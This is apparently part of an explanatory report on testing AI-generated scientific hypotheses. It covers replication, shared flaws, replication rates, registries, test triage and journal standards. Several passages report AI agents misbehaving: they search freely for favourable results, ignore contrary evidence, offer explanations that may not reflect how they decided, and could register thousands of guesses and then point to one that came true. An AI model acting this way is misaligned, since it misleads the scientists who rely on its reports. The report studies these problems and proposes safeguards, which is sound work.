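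Burger told Öz that the problem is usually real data that a model distorts somewhere in a long series of processing steps, rather than an invented dataset. Researchers should therefore keep the raw measurements, mark every value that a model has added or changed, and repeat the main analysis without those values. In the two-gene example, this would take minutes and the correlation would disappear.

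## Replication, registration and the capacity to test

Repeating an analysis without its AI-generated values takes minutes, but it cannot reveal a fault in the original measurements. Finding such a fault requires a new experiment, and which faults that experiment can reveal depends on how much it shares with the original.

### What each kind of repeat rules out

Suppose an AI agent suggests that a drug reduces scarring. A laboratory tests the drug on cells with a dye that glows where scar tissue forms, and the treated cells glow half as brightly as untreated cells. But the drug only dims the dye and has no effect on scar tissue.

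A second team could reproduce the result by recalculating it from the same images. This would rule out coding errors and misreported numbers, but not the possibility that the treated cells happened to have less scarring from the start. Replicating the experiment on fresh cells would make that unlikely, and doing so in another laboratory would also rule out local problems such as a contaminated bottle. But the treated cells would still glow half as brightly, because both laboratories used the same dye. Only a different method, such as measuring collagen (the main protein in scars) chemically, would show that the drug does not work.

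When two methods disagree, researchers have to work out which one is wrong, or whether they measured different things. Even a replication requires researchers to decide what the original claim is about. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2009 study of US political behaviour that showed participants something about President Obama. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president or the leader of the participants' own country. One failed replication does not refute a claim, because the cause may be chance, an unnoticed difference between the studies or a mistake by the second team.

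### Two tests with the same flaw

In the earlier example of 1,000 hypotheses, each test detects 80% of the true ones and wrongly passes 5% of the false ones. A second, independent test raises the share of positives that are true from about 14% to about 72%, leaving 6.4 true positives and about 2.5 false ones. The second round also requires far fewer tests than the first, because only the 58 hypotheses that passed need retesting. A third test would raise the share to about 98%, but the three tests together would reject almost half of the true hypotheses.

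The calculation assumes that a false hypothesis has only the usual 5% chance of passing again after it has passed once. But a drug that dims the dye will pass every time. The table shows how the 72% changes when some of the first round's false positives come from a flaw that the second test shares.

| False positives caused by the shared flaw | True positives left | False positives left | Share that is true |
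|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 | 2.5 | 72% |
| 20% | 6.4 | 11.9 | 35% |
| 50% | 6.4 | 26.0 | 20% |
| All | 6.4 | 49.5 | 11% |

In the last row, the second test does slight harm because it rejects some true hypotheses and no false ones. In the 20% row, a third test with the same flaw would leave the share at about 34%, while a test of equal quality without the flaw would raise it to about 90%. A laboratory with money for one more test should usually choose a different method.

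Asking several AI models to check a claim is a weak substitute for testing it. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) argues that agreement among models is not independent verification. This is supported by evidence that AI reviewers given papers with planted errors tended to miss the same ones.

### How often published claims replicate

The largest recent project to replicate human-made claims is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), 865 researchers took part. For the replication study, Tyner and colleagues drew positive claims from papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, and tested claims from 164 of those papers. Most tests used samples large enough to almost certainly detect an effect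 of the original size. The researchers counted a replication as successful if it gave a statistically significant result in the original direction.

| Field | Papers replicated | Success rate | Median original effect | Median effect in replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 17.0 of 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 10.2 of 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Education | 8.2 of 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
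| Political science | 7.8 of 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Psychology | 28.4 of 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Sociology | 9.2 of 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| All | 80.8 of 164 | 49.3% | 0.25 | 0.10 |

The counts include fractions because the team tested several claims from some papers. Effects are correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The differences between fields could easily be due to chance, so the table does not show that education research is more reliable than economics. The overall replication rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across 13 definitions of success. The most generous definition pooled the replication with the original result, which the replication was meant to test.

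Older projects found similar or lower rates. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recounts a 2015 project on 100 psychology papers, in which 97% of the original studies had significant results but only 36% of the replications did. The New York Times (2026) gives 39% for the same project, the share of replications that the replicating teams judged successful. It also reports that fewer than half of 50 cancer-biology experiments replicated. That project had planned 193 experiments, but the team had to abandon most of them, often because the original papers left out details and their authors did not supply them. In Brazil, a network of laboratories repeated 47 biomedical experiments and reported in 2025 that between 15% and 45% replicated, depending on the criterion.

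A replication rate can differ from the share of claims that are true, because replications miss some true claims and support some false ones. If SCORE's replications detected 90% of the true claims and found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 2.5% of the false ones, a 49% success rate would mean that about 53% of the claims were true. True effects are often smaller than the first study reported, which makes them harder to detect. If the replications detected only 75% of the true claims, the same success rate would mean that about 65% of the claims were true.

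None of these figures can be used as an estimate for AI proposals. Every claim in SCORE had already passed a statistical test and, in nearly all cases, peer review. In the example of 1,000 hypotheses, the published claims correspond to the 58 positives, while new AI proposals correspond to all 1,000, so 49% would probably be far too high for them. SCORE also covered studies of people, whereas many AI proposals concern crystals, genes or drugs.

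An AI agent that has already analysed data and reports a positive result is easier to compare with a human researcher, but its rate of false positives could be higher or lower. Agents that searched freely for a finding reported false effects in up to 98% of simulated trials, while a procedure called "lock before reveal" brought false positives close to the intended 5%. Agents also handle contrary evidence badly. Harshit Bisht and colleagues, in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised a belief after a refutation in only 26% of cases.

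AI proposals are also probably more alike than proposals from the same number of independent research groups. Bisht and colleagues gave about 100 papers on materials and biology to 12 models from four developers and asked for new hypotheses extending the work. Answers from different developers' models were almost as similar as repeated answers from one model (0.64 against 0.72 for the materials papers, on a scale where 1 is identical). Taking ten hypotheses from ten models instead of ten from one raised the effective number of distinct ideas only from 2.9 to 3.6. If such ideas rest on a common mistake, they will fail together, and the success rate of one batch may be a poor predictor of the next.

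The direct way to get a baseline replication rate is to replicate a random sample of AI-generated claims, as SCORE did for human ones. A sample of 100 would give the rate to within about 10 percentage points.

### The backlog of untested hypotheses

Laboratories would have to fit such a project in among experiments they already want to run. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. Of these, 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) reports that respondents most often named physical experiments and data collection as their main constraint, with 24% of all respondents and 30% of those in the physical sciences and engineering doing so.

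Checking also uses some of the time that AI saves. Respondents saved almost seven hours a week on average. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking AI outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

These are self-reports, and Hall notes that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, which may have over-represented frequent AI users. The survey does not show that AI caused the backlogs to grow, since tighter budgets or staff shortages would have the same effect. The researchers also did not measure the quality of the waiting hypotheses, though Codreanu told Gamble that many seem worth considering (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026). Their quality matters because better selection would solve a backlog of poor ideas, while a backlog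 of good ones would need more laboratories.

### A public record of AI hypotheses

Several success counts in the earlier cases, such as the 736 GNoME crystals that outside laboratories made, mean little because nobody recorded the failures. Bisht and colleagues propose a central registry to which every AI system would submit its hypotheses, in a standard machine-readable format, before any simulation or automated experiment begins. It would keep failed hypotheses, so anyone could calculate how often a system is right.

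The failures would also be useful for training models. In 2016 Paul Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failed attempts to make crystals. Its recommended conditions for new compounds produced crystals 89% of the time, compared with 78% for experienced chemists. A registry could also reveal when hundreds of agents are proposing the same idea, so that their agreement isn't mistaken for independent support.

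Registration takes an AI system almost no effort, because a developer can build it into the software as an automatic step. Bisht and colleagues argue that skipping it would then be deliberate, though they admit that getting everyone to agree on one registry and comply would be hard. Companies have a reason to keep promising drug candidates secret. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, a forum post about a registry in a neighbouring field, raises another problem. A failed experiment is weak evidence if the people who ran it were not competent, so somebody has to review the entries, and the best reviewers have more valuable work to do.

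Scientists have tried registries for human research on a large scale. Vaccaro notes that ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, holds more than half a million entries, and that a general registry run by the Center for Open Science holds more than 100,000. Registered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results. Seventeen of 30 large US government-funded trials on heart disease published before 2000 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published afterwards, when registration had become standard. In psychology, Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, while only 44% of Registered Reports did. Journals accept Registered Reports based on the study plan, before there are results. Part of the gap may arise because researchers choose Registered Reports for hypotheses they doubt.

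A central registry for AI hypotheses is still only a proposal, and it would need rules that human registries lack. An agent could register 10,000 guesses and later point to the one that came true. Readers would therefore need to see the size of each batch, and developers would have to register both the candidates and the rule used to select which ones to test in the laboratory.

An agent could also search for a favourable result before it registers anything. Vaccaro shows how much such a search can affect the findings of experiments on AI models. She tested whether showing a model an irrelevant number pulls its later estimates towards that number, as it does with people. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and analysis choices, the effect ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative, so a researcher could have registered whichever combination gave the desired answer. Her registration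 template requires the exact model version, the full prompts, and a record of what the researcher tried beforehand. A registry of AI hypotheses could require the same information, and an agent's logs could supply most of it automatically. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to keep a record that links each result to the hypothesis behind it, which would let a registry update automatically when results arrive.

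### Choosing what to test

A registry records what happened to hypotheses but does not determine which to test. *Epistemic Throughput* (You, 2026) describes this problem: a quick screen can cover every candidate, but a resource-intensive check can cover only a few. Suppose a screen passes 60% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones. It would pass 6 true and 99 false hypotheses from the 1,000 in the running example. The laboratory would then run about 105 tests instead of 1,000, and about half of its positive results would be correct, up from 14%. However, the screen would also discard four true hypotheses.

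DeBardeleben would choose which hypotheses to test by their plausibility, the cost of testing them, and how much a result would reduce uncertainty. The simplest version is an expected-value calculation. Suppose a laboratory has £80,000 and three AI proposals, and its tests detect 80% of true hypotheses. The expected benefit of a test is the probability that the hypothesis is true, times 0.8, times the benefit if it is true.

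| Proposal | Probability true | Benefit if true | Cost of test | Expected benefit | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New use for an existing drug | 30% | £200,000 | £20,000 | £48,000 | £28,000 |
| New disease mechanism | 2% | £10 million | £50,000 | £160,000 | £110,000 |
| New battery material | 10% | £500,000 | £50,000 | £40,000 | −£10,000 |

The laboratory should test the drug and the mechanism. The battery material is five times as likely to be real as the mechanism, but it is not worth testing at this price.

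A cheaper first check can improve the plan. Suppose the laboratory can examine the mechanism in existing patient data for £5,000, with the usual 80% power and 5% false-positive rate. The mechanism has a 6.5% chance of passing, and if it does, its probability of being true rises from 2% to about 25%. Running the £50,000 experiment only after a pass brings the average total cost to £8,250. The expected benefit falls to £128,000, because a true hypothesis is more likely to fail one of two tests than a single test, but the expected gain after costs rises to about £120,000. The chance of ending up with a false positive falls from 4.9% to about 0.2%, provided the two tests do not share a flaw.

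All of this depends on a guessed probability. If the mechanism's true probability is 0.5% instead of 2%, going straight to the experiment loses £10,000 on average. Nobody knows the real figure for most AI systems, so the record of failures is very important for triage. The calculation also leaves out what researchers can learn from a negative result. If 40 candidates rest on the same assumption, an experiment that refutes the assumption makes 40 tests unnecessary. That experiment may deserve priority even if it produces nothing else useful.

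Scoring by expected value may also lead laboratories to favour safe projects, because cheap tests of likely ideas are the easiest to justify. Almost half of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey said that AI already encourages safer, more incremental work. Codreanu told Gamble that he expects AI to help with scoring, but said the hard part is deciding what to optimise.

*The Verification Bottleneck* proposes combining statistical thresholds with prediction markets and anomaly detection. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a claim passes its test, and the price estimates the probability that it will. When researchers ran such markets on replications of 103 studies in psychology, economics and other social sciences, the markets correctly predicted the outcome 73% of the time. The traders could read a finished paper with its sample size and p-value, which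 help a great deal. An untested proposal has no such results to read, and experts' ratings of such ideas hardly predicted how the experiments turned out. A market also needs some of the tests to take place, because the contracts pay out on their results.

Anomaly detection flags claims that look unlike what a field already knows. It can catch, for example, the unusual mix of symmetry types on GNoME's stable list. But an anomaly may also be a discovery. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with fivefold symmetry, which crystallographers thought impossible, and colleagues were hostile to the finding for years. He received a Nobel prize for it in 2011. A flag is therefore a better reason to test a claim sooner than to discard it.

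### Labels for how far a claim has been tested

Even with good triage, most AI proposals will wait a long time for a test, and people will read and cite them meanwhile. *The Verification Bottleneck* suggests giving each claim a status based on how thoroughly anyone has checked it, with explicit conditions for raising or lowering that status. In the drug cases, such a label would have shown readers that vorinostat had worked in organoids but not yet in patients, and that baricitinib had reduced deaths in large trials although its proposed antiviral mechanism remained unconfirmed. The baricitinib case shows that a treatment and its explanation need separate labels.

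Some fields already grade the strength of evidence for a claim. Particle physicists speak of "evidence" for a new particle when chance would produce the signal about once in 740 tries, and of a "discovery" when it would do so about once in 3.5 million. Medical guideline writers use a system called GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence from very low to high. In 2021 NASA scientists proposed a seven-step scale for claims of life on other planets, which starts with a possible signal and ends with independent confirmation.

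Someone has to assign the labels and keep them current, and journals are slow at this. The A-Lab team's correction appeared more than two years after its paper. Labels can also mislead if they only count tests. A drug that dims a dye could be labeled "replicated three times" if every test used that dye, so the label should list the methods used and who ran the tests.

### More laboratory time

Better selection and labelling improve the use of existing laboratories but do not add to them. DeepTech gives the example of a group whose monthly ideas grow from 10 to 100 while its monthly tests grow from 8 to 10, so the share it can test falls from 80% to 10%.

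Funders can buy time in existing laboratories. Google DeepMind recommends that public research bodies rent out bench space and instrument time, following the US national laboratories, which let outside scientists use their equipment. The company has set up its own laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute in London, and pays independent scientists to test hypotheses they developed with Co-Scientist. This directly addresses the shortage of testing capacity, but a developer that pays for tests of its own system has a stake in the results. Registering the tests in advance and publishing all of them would reduce that problem.

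Automated laboratories are the more ambitious option. The US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a national network of them, and the UK has the £81 million Materials Innovation Factory. According to DeepTech, the foundation also gave Northwestern University $20 million in July 2026 for the DREAM Cloud Lab. Researchers will describe remotely what they want a protein to do, AI will design candidates, and machines will make and test them. The plan is to cover more than 300,000 proteins in four years, or about 200 a day. If the grant paid for everything, each protein would cost less than $67.

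That price is possible because every protein goes through much the same procedure. James Zou of Stanford University told Hall that automation still works mostly for some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder with animals. The laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive. Running many experiments also doesn't ensure that the results are interpreted correctly, as the A-Lab's 41 claimed compounds showed. An automated laboratory that uses one assay for every experiment will repeat that assay's flaws 300,000 times, so it should spend part of its budget checking a random sample of results by another method.

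### Should AI proposals meet a stricter standard?

Journals have to decide how much of this testing to require before they publish. One argument for requiring more for AI proposals is accountability. Mo (2026), in *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm*, points out that peer review developed around human contributors, whom others could question and punish. An AI agent has no career to lose. Yglesias, in *What Happens When Science Becomes Faster Than Peer Review?*, adds that a model's explanation of its decision may not describe how it reached that decision.

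Base rates provide a further argument. Suppose 10% of the hypotheses from scientists are true, but only 1% of those from an AI system are. With the test from the earlier example, 64% of the scientists' hypotheses that passed would be true, compared with 14% of the AI system's. Raising the AI system's figure to 64% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.45%. Keeping the same power at that rate would take roughly 70% more participants or samples.

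Philosophers have long distinguished how someone arrives at an idea from what justifies it, which counts against a stricter standard for AI-generated hypotheses. August Kekulé said that a dream gave him the ring structure of benzene, but chemists accept it because of later evidence. On this view, a good experiment supports a hypothesis equally well whether a person or an AI proposed it. A stricter standard would also be hard to enforce, because it would give scientists a reason to hide their use of AI. Nor do human hypotheses deserve much leniency, since only about half of the published claims in SCORE replicated.

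The base-rate argument is sound, but it depends on the size of the search. A human team that screens a million compounds has the same problem as an AI agent that does, while a scientist who tests one AI suggestion with a strong rationale may not have it. Journals would do better to set the statistical standard by how many hypotheses were considered, and to apply it to everyone. They can reasonably ask for more records from AI agents, since agents can easily log every step and people cannot. They can also require a named person to be accountable for the paper, whatever produced the idea.

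Current rules mostly follow that last approach. Nature and Science have refused since 2023 to list AI systems as authors, because an author must be able to take responsibility for the work, and both require researchers to disclose substantial use of AI. Since 2005, leading medical journals have published clinical trials only if the researchers registered them before enrolling patients, and this includes trials of AI-designed drugs. None of these rules requires stronger evidence when the hypothesis came from an AI.

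Funders have responded mainly to the number of applications. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health has accepted no more than six applications a year from each lead researcher and has refused to consider any that AI substantially developed. Google DeepMind reports that the UK's Medical Research Council has brought back interviews for shortlisted applicants, because polished writing is no longer a sign of a good proposal. Interviews cost more and may favour established scientists. They can show whether an applicant understands the hypothesis, but not whether it is true.
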